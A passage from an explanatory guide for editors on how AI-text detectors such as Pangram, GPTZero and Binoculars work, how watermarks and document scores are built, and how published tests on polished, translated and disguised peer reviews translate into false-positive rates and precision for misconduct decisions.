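*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a method that compares a text with close variants of it. A second model produces many variants by replacing some of the words, and the detector checks whether the original is more probable than the variants. A chatbot's sentence is already close to the most probable way of making its point, so almost every change lowers the probability. A person's sentence usually isn't, so a change can raise the probability, as replacing "damp" with "moist" in the second ending probably would.

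This takes a lot of computing. Emi and Spero tested the method with 100 variants of each text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) gets a similar comparison from a single pass, because the LLM already supplies probabilities for all the alternatives at each position. The software subtracts the probability of a typical choice from that of the actual words, then divides by the standard deviation.

Binoculars, another open method, deals with the missing prompt by using two related LLMs. It divides the log of the text's perplexity under one model by the log of a baseline, which measures how surprising the second model's predictions are to the first. The baseline estimates how much surprise to expect in the text even if an LLM wrote it. A perplexity of 10 looks human if the baseline is 6, and machine-made if it is 12.

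All these methods work best when the LLM inside the detector resembles the one that wrote the text. The companies behind the popular chatbots don't release their main models, so detectors use smaller open models instead, and these resemble the chatbots less as the chatbots improve. *AdaDetectGPT* describes a method that learns from examples how to use the probabilities, because raw probabilities alone may not give the best result.

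### Training on pairs of texts

To build a trained classifier, developers give a neural network many texts labelled as human or AI and adjust it until it reproduces the labels. Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin's AI detector are all trained classifiers.

The network will use any difference between the two sets of texts, including irrelevant ones. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by the company's own staff, shows a public collection of scientific papers in which the human text is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal capitals. A network trained on that collection could score well by checking for capital letters.

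Pangram's method is designed to make style the only difference between the human and AI texts. Emi and Spero collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including three million scientific papers. For a human essay, an LLM suggests a title and then writes a new essay, which they call a mirror, with that title and about the same length. They also remove openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would make the AI text too easy to detect.

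Most of these pairs are easy to tell apart, so adding more of them at random soon stops helping. Emi and Spero therefore looked for difficult cases:

1. Train a first version on a few hundred thousand texts.
2. Run it on millions of other human documents and collect some of those it wrongly flags.
3. Generate a mirror for each, add both texts to the training set and train again.
4. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

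On human-written documents the company had set aside for testing, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for scientific papers it fell from 1.54% to 0.04%. These are the company's own figures, and the test documents came from the same sources as the training data, which makes the test easier than screening a journal's submissions.

Training a detector on a chatbot's output doesn't guarantee that it will work well. OpenAI trained one partly on text from its own models and withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

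### Scoring the extent of editing

Neither "human" nor "AI" accurately describes a text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. In *EditLens*, a paper from Pangram and two universities, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) estimate how much editing took place. They had LLMs edit human texts following a range of instructions, from correcting mistakes to making the text more descriptive. They then measured how much each edited version differed from its original, for example by counting how many of its phrases had a close match in the original. These measures agreed moderately well with the judgement of three human readers.

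Finally, they trained a model to predict the distance from the edited version alone, since people running a detector rarely have the original. Earlier detectors gave most AI-polished texts a score close to either 0 or 1, whereas EditLens scores rose gradually with the amount of polishing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) labels texts with EditLens scores below 0.16 as human, those above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as edited. The published version of EditLens was trained on reviews, news, fiction and educational web pages, but not on scientific papers. Pangram (2026) uses the EditLens technology in its version 3 detectors.

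Very different kinds of editing can also produce the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity. A text would score 0.2 if a chatbot changed half of it at an intensity of 0.4, and so would a text in which a chatbot completely rewrote a fifth. A journal that allows polishing but not drafting might accept the first text and question the second.

### Asking a general-purpose chatbot

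Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text used to be a poor test. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompt to 72 models released since July 2024. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was 55% accurate at judging whether a human or AI wrote the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, was 94% accurate.

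In a larger test on 24 public datasets, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate as Gemini on prose, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Most of the researchers work at universities, but one works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, which both had products in the test.

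Chatbots, unlike Pangram, can also quote the passages behind a verdict and give reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated LLMs. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, no more than four of the model's verdicts on the prose changed, about as many as when they reran the prompt. An editor can use such an explanation to find passages worth reading closely, but shouldn't present it to an author as the basis of the verdict. The rules against uploading confidential manuscripts apply to this method too.

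### Watermarks

The company that runs a chatbot could make detection much easier by marking the text as the chatbot generates it. In one scheme Emi and Spero describe, the software favours a set of "green" words, and anyone who knows the set can count them. Typically a secret key picks a new set at each step, so readers don't notice a pattern.

If half of all words are green, a person's 200-word passage will contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above the average, which should happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million passages. Google's SynthID-Text, which marks text from Gemini, also uses a secret key to influence which of the likely words the model chooses.

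A journal can rarely rely on watermarks. It would need each provider's key or checking tool, and an author can choose a chatbot that leaves no watermark or run an openly available LLM themselves. Emi and Spero also cite studies in which paraphrasing the text with another model removed the watermark. They called watermark detection impractical in 2024, and although they sell the main alternative, these obstacles remain. A machine-written text may therefore have no watermark. If a text does have one, it certainly passed through a chatbot, though perhaps only for polishing.

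### From windows to a document score

A detector can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it splits a long document into windows, often of 50 to 350 words, and classifies each one separately. According to Adam and colleagues, GPTZero removes extra spaces, splits the document into consecutive windows if it is too long, scores each window, combines the scores and makes a final adjustment to reduce false positives. They list the average, the median and the maximum as possible ways of combining the scores but do not disclose which one GPTZero uses.

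The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a detector splits a 3,500-word paper into ten windows of 350 words and gives them AI probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02.

| How the software combines the windows | Document score |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 98% |
| Share of windows above 0.5 | 60% |
| Median | 58% |
| Average | 51% |
| Share of windows at 0.9 or above | 40% |

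The meaning of the percentage varies too. Pangram reports the shares of a document that it classifies as AI-generated, AI-assisted and human. Other detectors report their confidence in a single label. Adam and colleagues point out that a score of 50% could mean that the detector is certain about half the text or 50% confident about all of it. GPTZero avoids this ambiguity by treating "mixed" as a separate label with its own confidence.

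A text can therefore score 100% even if a person wrote some of it. If the detector reports a share, 100% means that it labelled every window as AI. Each window gets only one label, so three sentences that the author typed by hand count as AI if the rest of the window is machine-written. If the detector reports confidence, 100% is the highest score it can give, and it can still be wrong. A human draft that a chatbot has thoroughly polished can also score very high. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes Pangram's percentages as detector outputs "rather than independently established proportions of AI-generated text".

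A detector's error rate for whole papers can differ from its error rate for windows. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written windows, and a human-written paper of 7,000 words has 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one window is flagged is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the chance that more than half are flagged is practically zero. A journal that acts on any flagged window would therefore accuse many more honest authors than one that requires a majority.

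But the errors may not be independent. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, warn that an author's personal style could cause mistakes in window after window. In the extreme case, the detector would flag every window written by 1% of authors and none by anyone else, and a majority rule wouldn't protect that 1%. Saha and colleagues tested reviews short enough to fit mostly in one window, so they couldn't tell how common this is.

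### Setting the threshold

Whichever method produces the score, someone has to decide how high it must be before the software flags the text. A higher threshold protects more honest authors and misses more machine text. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, measured this trade-off for 18 open methods on peer reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. They used human reviews from before ChatGPT and had LLMs review the same papers. These are the results for Binoculars, the best of the 18, on reviews by GPT-4o:

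| Intended false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 45.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 33.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

With 1,000 reviews of each kind, the loosest setting would catch 452 machine-written reviews and wrongly flag about ten human ones. The strictest would catch only 171 and wrongly flag two, which is twice as many as Yu and colleagues had intended. They had chosen the thresholds using only ICLR reviews and then applied them to reviews from both conferences, so even a move between two similar conferences can make a strict setting flag more human reviews than intended.

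The same score means different things depending on the detector and the type of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, looked for the score threshold that gave each detector the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate. For Pangram it was 0.002 on restaurant reviews, 0.24 on news and 1.0 on novels. They therefore recommend choosing the highest acceptable false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap, and then setting the threshold to stay within it on a relevant sample.

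A journal could do this with manuscripts it received before ChatGPT's release, if its confidentiality rules allow it, but it would need a lot of them. When a detector flags none of n human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram missed only about 1% of AI text from most models when its false-positive rate was capped at 0.01%. But they had 1,992 human passages, so even one flag would have exceeded the cap, and with no flags the true rate could still have been as high as 0.15%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a journal would need about 3,000 old manuscripts and no flags.

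### Results on purely human and fully generated text

Detectors do best when a text is entirely human-written or entirely AI-generated. The people who test them often have a stake in the results. Yu and colleagues, who worked at Oracle, Intel Labs and other companies, were proposing their own detection method. Adam and colleagues compared their employer's product with its competitors on 1,000 human and 1,000 generated scientific abstracts. Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, received some funding from Google Cloud's research programme and declared no conflicts of interest. Their test compared human passages from six everyday genres with AI versions by four LLMs. Saha and colleagues, who are academics, tested reviews of papers from 2017 or earlier.

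| Test | Detector | Recall on generated text | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, peer reviews | Binoculars | 45–86% | 1% |
| Jabarian and Imas, everyday genres | Pangram | 97–99% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 97–99.8% | 0.7% |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | Pangram 3.0 | 98.3% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% |
| Adam and colleagues, abstracts | GPTZero | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| | Pangram 3.1 | 87.2% | 0% |
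| Desai and colleagues, 24 datasets | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% |

The ranges cover different LLMs. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 for Jabarian and Imas. The false-positive rates for Adam and colleagues are calculated from their accuracy and recall.

The commercial detectors' low false-positive rates are the most convincing result, because testers with competing interests found them. Pangram flagged no human text in any of these tests, including the one GPTZero ran. The recall results are less certain and tend to favour whoever runs the test. Pangram missed 13% of the generated abstracts in GPTZero's comparison, while GPTZero missed 10% of AI text in the comparison that Pangram's Emi and Spero published in 2024.

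Open methods did much worse, and their results varied widely. In Yu and colleagues' test, no open method except Binoculars caught more than about 19% of reviews by the three commercial LLMs at a 1% false-positive rate. Fast-DetectGPT caught 10% of Gemini's reviews in that test, but Saha and colleagues found that it caught every fully generated review by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Its recall fell to about 70% on reviews that newer models such as GPT-5 wrote from more varied prompts. In GPTZero's test on abstracts, it caught 4%. The results depend on the LLM that wrote the text, the stand-in model and the threshold, so an editor who downloads a free detector can't tell which of these figures applies. Jabarian and Imas found that an older open classifier, trained on text from GPT-2, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

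The human texts in these tests are mostly old and public, so a company may have trained its detector on some of them, which would make the false-positive rates look lower than they are. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their reviews. Newer text avoids this problem, but nobody can be sure that a human wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and Desai and colleagues can't say which detector was right.

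None of these tests used full scientific papers. The reviews in Saha and colleagues' test were about 350 words long, and the documents in Desai and colleagues' collection averaged 751 words. NeurIPS tested different window sizes for screening its 2026 position papers, but an editor who applies the table to a 7,000-word article with equations and a reference list is still extrapolating.

### When a vendor's error rate doesn't carry over

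*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram's new detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human-written documents, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides an outside check on the false-positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged two of the 20,100 web pages in the study's human control group, or about one in 10,000. The difference from the company's figure could easily be due to chance.

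The 0.34% figure for missed text was less reliable. In the same study, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested it on mathematical proofs. On text extracted from PDFs, it caught 32% of the AI-written proofs at its normal settings. Choosing a new threshold that allowed 0.1% false positives raised that to 66%. The paper presents a rival detector, but recalibrating Pangram gave it a fair chance. A mathematics journal that relied on the 0.34% figure would put far too much trust in a "human" result.

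The file can cause errors. Extracting text from a PDF can scramble equations, and software that reads the page as an image can insert symbols common in LLM output into human-written text. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Pangram 4.1's documentation warns about PDF extraction and says the detector isn't meant for reference sections or AI translations. An editor can avoid some of these problems by removing the references and using the author's Word or LaTeX file.

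A detector's error rates also apply only to the version tested. GPTZero complains that academic papers often ignore changes to detectors. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, recorded which versions it used because companies can update them without notice. Some updates change a document's score without changing the underlying model. Pangram's update of 15 May 2026 changed only how the software divides documents longer than 450 words. A little earlier, Pangram had acknowledged that its previous version sometimes labelled the later parts of long AI-generated documents as human.

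Old versions of a detector also become unavailable. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), Pangram 3 was to remain available only until 30 September. An author accused in the summer because of its score may be unable to repeat the test in December. An editor should therefore save the version number, the date, the exact text and the score of each window when running the check.

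## Edited, translated and disguised text

Detectors do best on text that is purely human or fully generated, but most people who write with a chatbot produce something in between. Saha and colleagues cite usage data showing that in nearly two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to change text they have supplied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in two surveys of past ICML reviewers, about 70% said they were likely to use an LLM to polish a review. The figure is rough because only 224 of the 1,600 people asked replied. People who build detectors also work this way. For *SnapJudge*, the researchers drafted most of the main text, had Claude polish it and then revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had Claude translate them.

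Many rules allow an LLM to edit text but not to supply its ideas. The language-processing conference EMNLP told its 2025 reviewers that an LLM could paraphrase, proofread or correct the grammar of a review but could not supply its substance. The more permissive of ICML's two policies let reviewers polish their text with an LLM, but not ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or an outline. Publishers that exempt copy-editing from disclosure make a similar distinction for manuscripts. These rules depend on where the ideas came from, but a detector analyzes only the text.

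### How polished reviews score

Saha and colleagues tested whether a conference could enforce a polishing-only rule. They started with 3,499 reviews of papers from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had chatbots, and had LLMs write others for the same papers, for a total of 50,156. The reviews have five levels of AI involvement:

1. **Human.** The original review.
2. **Polished.** An LLM improved the grammar, flow and clarity of the review, with instructions to preserve its content and without seeing the paper. The researchers discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original.
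3. **Expanded.** An LLM extracted the key points of a human review, then elaborated on them with the paper at hand. On average, 163 words of key points became a review of 679 words.
4. **Generated from an elaborate prompt.** The LLM received the paper, the conference's guidelines and general advice on reviewing.
5. **Generated from a basic prompt.** The LLM received only the paper and the guidelines.

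A rule that allows only polishing permits the first two levels and forbids the last two. Saha and colleagues also counted the third level as a breach because the LLM did more than polish the text, although they say "mixed" describes it best.

They ran five detectors on the reviews. For Pangram and GPTZero, which also have a "Mixed" label, they counted only "AI" as a flag, to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt. For the three open methods, they set thresholds that produced no flags on a separate set of human reviews. These are the shares flagged in the harder part of the test, which used five LLMs and at least four prompts per level:

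| Level | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Polished | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Expanded | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Generated, elaborate prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Generated, basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |

Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly all of the fully generated reviews, but they labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished ones as AI. Saha and colleagues checked these polished reviews by hand and found no new technical content, so the flags were false alarms. Binoculars and the log-likelihood method, which scores text only by how probable its words are, flagged almost no polished reviews but missed most of the generated ones.

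NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, and Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false-positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That assumes every reviewer polishes their reviews with a chatbot. If 70% do, as the ICML surveys suggest, the number would be about 1,600.

Even among reviewers who follow the same rule, the risk of being flagged also depends on the chatbot they use. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished and 5.5% of those that Qwen 3 had polished. GPTZero flagged 1.3% and 9.2%, respectively.

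The "Mixed" label doesn't reliably identify text that a person and a chatbot produced together. GPTZero applied it to about 86% of the polished reviews, while Pangram applied it to about 22% and labelled 75% "Human". Pangram labelled only 5.8% of the expanded reviews "Mixed" and nearly all the rest "AI", although a person had supplied the assessment.

Saha and colleagues then tried to improve on these results by giving Fast-DetectGPT parts of the paper under review. This raised its recall by three to six percentage points but doubled its false-positive rate on polished reviews to 9.5%. They also trained a classifier on the reviews, which flagged only 1.4% of the polished ones. But when they tested it on reviews from an LLM left out of the training data, its false-positive rate on polished reviews ranged from 0% to 11.5%, depending on the LLM. This matters because a conference can't know in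 advance which chatbots its reviewers will use.

The commercial detectors may have seen the original reviews in training, but Saha and colleagues argue that this would only make the detectors look better than they are, so it doesn't weaken the finding about polished text.

### Translation, grammar tools and prompts

Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion the grammar checker Grammarly made on 100 human-written reviews. Pangram labelled 89 of the edited reviews "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". They conclude that this kind of editing is safe, but with only 100 reviews the true rate of "AI" labels could be as high as 3%, about the same as for polishing.

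Saha and colleagues had no collection of reviews in other languages, so they translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, using Google Translate in one direction and DeepL in the other. Pangram classified some of the translated reviews as fully AI-generated, at least about 1% in every experiment. The experiments only approximate the case of a reviewer who drafts in Japanese, whose text would differ from an English review translated into Japanese and back. Conferences haven't said clearly whether rules that allow AI only for polishing also allow translation, though Saha and colleagues think they should.

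Asking the LLM to polish in a personal style, such as British English with short sentences, left 2.4% of reviews labelled "AI".

The wording of the prompt mattered much more. LLMs tended to add content when the prompt included the paper, set a word limit longer than the draft, or didn't tell them to preserve the content. In one example, the LLM added technical criticism that the reviewer had never made. Pangram applied the label "AI" to about 20% of reviews polished without these safeguards. Saha and colleagues used another LLM to find the additions, and it agreed with human judges on 88% of 50 pairs.

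These flags are harder to dismiss as false alarms. The reviewer meant to comply, but part of the assessment now comes from a chatbot, much as the agronomist's paragraph gained a claim about saving water. Reviewers can reduce the risk by telling the chatbot to add nothing and comparing its version with their draft. They also shouldn't give the chatbot the paper itself, which many journals forbid.

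### Detectors built for mixed text

Some researchers have built detectors that try to classify text by the source of its content, regardless of style. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNUTS*, assembled 315,535 reviews in six categories and grouped them on this basis under three labels. Human reviews count as "Human" even if an LLM has translated or polished them, but as "Mix" if an LLM has cut and extended them. Generated reviews count as "AI", even if a second LLM has paraphrased them. The team's detector, CoCoDet, learns to predict this label, the source of the content and the source of the final wording, so that it can tell the two sources apart.

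CoCoDet wrongly flagged 3.89% of polished reviews, compared with 7.84% for the best existing detector Chen and colleagues tested. Pangram's rate was lower in Saha and colleagues' test, at 3.1%, but that figure doesn't count "Mix" as a false alarm, as Chen and colleagues do. By their standard, Pangram's rate would be about 25%, though the two tests used different reviews. CoCoDet caught 97% of reviews by two LLMs it had not seen in training, but only 85% of those by a third. It flagged one of 8,624 human reviews from 2013 to 2017. It has been trained only on English reviews in computer science.

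Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, compare a review's ideas with those an LLM would have. Different LLMs tend to make the same points about a paper, while people make more unusual ones. The method has four steps:

1. Split the review into separate claims and keep those that evaluate the paper, suggest changes or ask questions.
2. Have several LLMs review the same paper with the same overall score.
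3. Find the closest match for each claim among the LLMs' claims and measure how similar the two are.
4. Combine these similarities with measures of how predictable the words are, and classify the review as human, LLM-refined or AI-generated.

The typical similarity was about 0.73 for generated reviews and 0.64 for both human and polished ones, so polishing left the ideas recognisably human. Sem-Detect labelled fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews "AI", but it also classified 35% of untouched human reviews as LLM-refined. That error does no harm under a rule that allows polishing, but under a total ban it would falsely accuse about a third of reviewers who had not used an LLM.

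Sem-Detect's recall fell from 91% to 67% on reviews from unfamiliar LLMs, and to 65% when the prompts were also new. Its "AI" labels remained reliable, with 96% or 97% precision, because most of its mistakes were labeling generated reviews as polished. Duarte and colleagues warn that better models may one day make points as original as a person's, which would undermine the method.

It would also be hard to adapt to manuscripts. An LLM can review the same paper that a reviewer was sent, but it can't write an independent version of a study without the data, so an editor would have nothing to compare with the author's ideas.

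### Who had the idea and who wrote the words

In *PeerPrism*, Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues label the source of a review's ideas separately from the source of its words. They had six LLMs rewrite 674 reviews of 160 papers, rebuild them from their main points, expand them, or merge them with four LLM reviews. The full dataset has 20,690 reviews, including the originals and fully generated ones. The table shows how often two of the seven detectors they tested classified reviews as AI. Anchor compares a review with an LLM's review of the same paper, while Fast-DetectGPT measures how predictable the words are.

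| Review | Ideas | Words | Anchor | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Human | Human | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Rewritten | Human | LLM | 1.2% | 62.8% |
| Rebuilt from its main points | Human | LLM | 3.7% | 90.7% |
| Expanded | Mixed | LLM | 18.1% | 74.0% |
| Merged with four LLM reviews | Mixed | LLM | 41.2% | 81.3% |
| Fully generated | LLM | LLM | 88.9% | 89.3% |

(The text of the paper gives 25.8% for Fast-DetectGPT on rewritten reviews, but its chart shows that as DetectGPT's figure.)

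In the first and last rows, the two methods perform almost equally, with an accuracy of about 90%. In the rows between, Anchor responds mostly to the ideas and Fast-DetectGPT to the wording. A conference that compared them only on the usual test, telling human text from generated text, wouldn't learn that Anchor is more tolerant of rewriting. The originals date from 2021 to 2024, so reviewers may have used chatbots for some of the later ones, which could explain a few of the flags in the first row.

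### Deliberate disguise

Some people run chatbot text through software that rewrites it to look human. Saha and colleagues ran 2,000 reviews through one such commercial tool, once each. Among fully generated reviews, the share that Pangram labelled "AI" fell from 100% to 44.6%, though it labelled another 48.2% "Mixed". GPTZero's recall fell from 96.7% to 86.7%. The three open methods classified every disguised review as human.

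Disguising polished reviews also made the commercial detectors more likely to flag them. Pangram's false-positive rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%, but GPTZero's rose from 3.0% to 65.6%. A reviewer who polishes a review within the rules and then disguises it for fear of a false accusation may therefore make one far more likely.

CoCoDet caught 96% of generated reviews that experts had disguised by hand. But Saha and colleagues expect that repeatedly rewriting and rechecking a text would evade detectors more often than rewriting it once. A "human" label is therefore weak evidence that the writer followed the rule, especially if the writer had a reason to hide something.

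### The case for measuring the extent of editing

Defenders of newer detectors argue that software can now estimate how much an LLM changed a text, so it no longer has to label the text either "human" or "AI". EditLens does this for whole passages and *MixDetect* for individual words. MixDetect's scores rise after more AI editing, fall when a person edits AI text, and hardly change when a person edits human text. Their correlation with EditLens's scores is 0.91 to 0.94. Duarte and colleagues conclude that "effective detection and fairness to legitimate LLM use can coexist". Saha and colleagues tested Pangram 3.0, which has since been replaced by a newer version.

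SnapJudge offers the best evidence for this view. With only two labels, human and AI, its detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews, even at a threshold meant to flag 0.005% of human text. With a third label for polished text, the detectors labelled at most 2.3% of those reviews "AI". The version that takes page images as input labelled 0.4% or fewer "AI" and still caught at least 96.5% of LLM-written reviews. At 0.4%, the 1,600 false accusations in the NeurIPS example would fall to about 200, few enough for people to check individually.

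But the low rates may not hold for real polishing. The researchers had set the threshold so that at most 0.1% of their own polished passages would count as AI-generated, and on Saha and colleagues' harder reviews, the rate for the version that reads text was more than 20 times that. All the polished text used to train the detectors also came from a single prompt, applied once. In recent arXiv papers, the detectors classified at most 1.1% of passages as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as AI-generated. The researchers infer that people now use LLMs for much more than polishing, but detectors trained on one round of polishing may also classify text polished several times as AI-generated. Nobody knows how those papers were written, so neither explanation can be confirmed. The online demo now treats "polished" as human.

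Most tests of mixed text have the same weakness, which is that researchers create the mixtures with prompts instead of collecting real examples. *ARB* (2026) describes AITDNA, a dataset of logs of people writing with an LLM. Compared with these logs, several artificial collections misrepresent how much of the text the LLM contributes and how often the writing switches between human and machine. *OpAI-Bench* (2026) follows documents through nine successive versions with increasing AI involvement, and reports that the middle versions are often harder for detectors to classify than those at either end.

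Detectors can also label the same sentence differently depending on the text around it, as Pangram 4.1 did in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*. In the same trial, it rated an article 93% human although many of the article's passages were openly credited to ChatGPT. The trial was small and didn't measure a general error rate, but it is a reason not to accuse anyone over a single highlighted sentence.

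Even a perfect measure of how much a text was edited wouldn't show where the ideas came from. Changing the agronomist's "maybe" to "probably" strengthens a claim with a single word. An author writing in a second language might need a chatbot to replace most of the words in a draft without adding any new ideas. A publisher could use such a measure to enforce a limit on editing, but it would have to say how much is too much, which Springer Nature's phrase "extensive copy editing" does not.

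### Which rules an editor can check from the text

A total ban is the easiest policy to check, because any AI involvement breaks it and both "AI" and "Mixed" results count as flags. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly all the generated reviews and rarely or never flagged human ones. Pangram still flagged 92.8% of the generated reviews after they were disguised. A ban also covers polishing, but Pangram missed 75% of polished reviews and GPTZero missed 10.5%. Detectors therefore enforce a ban much more reliably against AI drafting than against AI polishing. Saha and colleagues warn that a ban mostly catches careless people and pushes determined ones to disguise their text better. It also takes away a tool that about 40% of respondents in the ICML surveys said they would be hampered without.

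**A polishing-only rule** can't be enforced with a detector's label alone. Saha and colleagues conclude this about peer reviews and think it probably holds wherever people use detectors to enforce such rules. Before their conference, ICML's organisers had similarly written that once they allowed polishing, they could no longer use certain detection tools to find violations.

When a detector scores a manuscript in short windows, an editor can learn more from the whole document than from any one window. Even if the detector wrongly labels 3% of polished windows "AI", it will almost never flag more than half the windows of a polished paper, as long as the errors are independent. A paper with a very high score therefore probably had more than light polishing, unless the author's or the chatbot's style sets off the detector throughout. To find out whether the ideas were the author's, an editor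 needs the draft from before the polishing.

**A disclosure rule** is easier to check if it covers every use of an LLM. A reliable flag on a paper without a declaration is then good evidence of a breach, just as it would be under a ban. If the rule exempts polishing, the flag could come from a permitted edit or from generated text that should have been declared, so the editor has the same problem as under a polishing-only rule. The problem also arises when authors declare polishing and the detector reports generated text, since they may have understated their use or had a thorough edit. Springer Nature made its rule easier to check this year by ending its exemption for AI copy-editing, but the change also put more honest authors at risk of breaking the rule.

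## Turning a detector score into a decision

An editor with a score still has to judge how likely it is that the flagged author broke the rule. For a batch of flagged texts, that likelihood is the precision, the share that break the rule. A vendor can't supply this number because it depends on both how often the detector errs and what share of the people being checked broke the rule.

### From error rates to precision

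Suppose a share b of N texts breaks the rule. A detector with recall r flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N texts follow the rule, and a detector with false-positive rate f flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A conference might have 75,000 reviews, about as many as NeurIPS had in 2025, and use a detector that catches 95% of the reviews that break the rule.

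| Base rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 14,250 | 1,800 | 89% |
| 2% | 3% | 1,425 | 2,205 | 39% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1,425 | 368 | 79% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1,425 | 74 | 95% |

The 3% rate is roughly the rate for commercial detectors on polished reviews, so it suits a conference where polishing is allowed and nearly everyone does it. When the base rate drops from 20% to 2%, the number of wrong flags changes little, but the number of correct flags falls by nine tenths. Most of the accused reviewers are then innocent, even though the detector works as well as before.

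The same formula is easier to use with more than one piece of evidence when it is written as odds. The odds that a flagged text broke the rule are the odds before the check multiplied by r/f. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. A detector with 95% recall and a 3% false-positive rate multiplies them by about 32, giving 32 to 49, which is the 39% in the table. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if its errors don't have the same causes as those of the first.

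The base rate is hard to estimate. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) gives one of the few figures that don't come from a text detector. The conference found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use LLMs but did, and a person verified every case. The true share was probably higher, because the method can miss violations and the total includes reviews by people whose policy allowed some LLM use. By contrast, Pangram labelled 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated, though Saha and colleagues think people partly wrote many of them. With a 3% false-positive rate, precision would be 24% at a base rate of 1% and 89% at 21%.

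An editor can also work backwards from the share of texts the detector flags. If that share is q, then

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

When the base rate is 2% and the false-positive rate is 3%, the detector flags 3,630 reviews, or 4.84%. An editor can recover the base rate by subtracting the 3% false-positive rate, which leaves 1.84 points, and dividing by 92, the difference between the detector's 95% sensitivity and its false-positive rate. An editor who believed the false-positive rate was 4% would get 0.9% from the same flags. When misuse is rare, small errors in the false-positive rate greatly distort the estimate. If the detector flags no more texts than its false-positive rate predicts, the flags are not evidence of misuse.

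### What a cap on false positives promises

Jabarian and Imas recommend a policy cap, which limits the false-positive rate to a level set in advance. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives 0.5% as an example in its account of their work. It reports that they also want regular audits because detectors, LLMs and disguising tools keep changing.

A 0.5% cap on the false-positive rate means that at most 0.5% of honest people are falsely accused, but a much larger share of the accusations can be false. If 2% of reviews break the rules, about one in five of the reviews flagged by a detector that just meets the cap is a false positive. A conference that wanted 99% of its accusations to be right would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Confirming that rate would take about 15,000 rule-abiding reviews without a single flag, and few journals have that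 many on file. A realistic cap is therefore strict enough for deciding whom to question, but often too loose to justify punishing people without questioning them first.

### A track that limited AI to copy-editing

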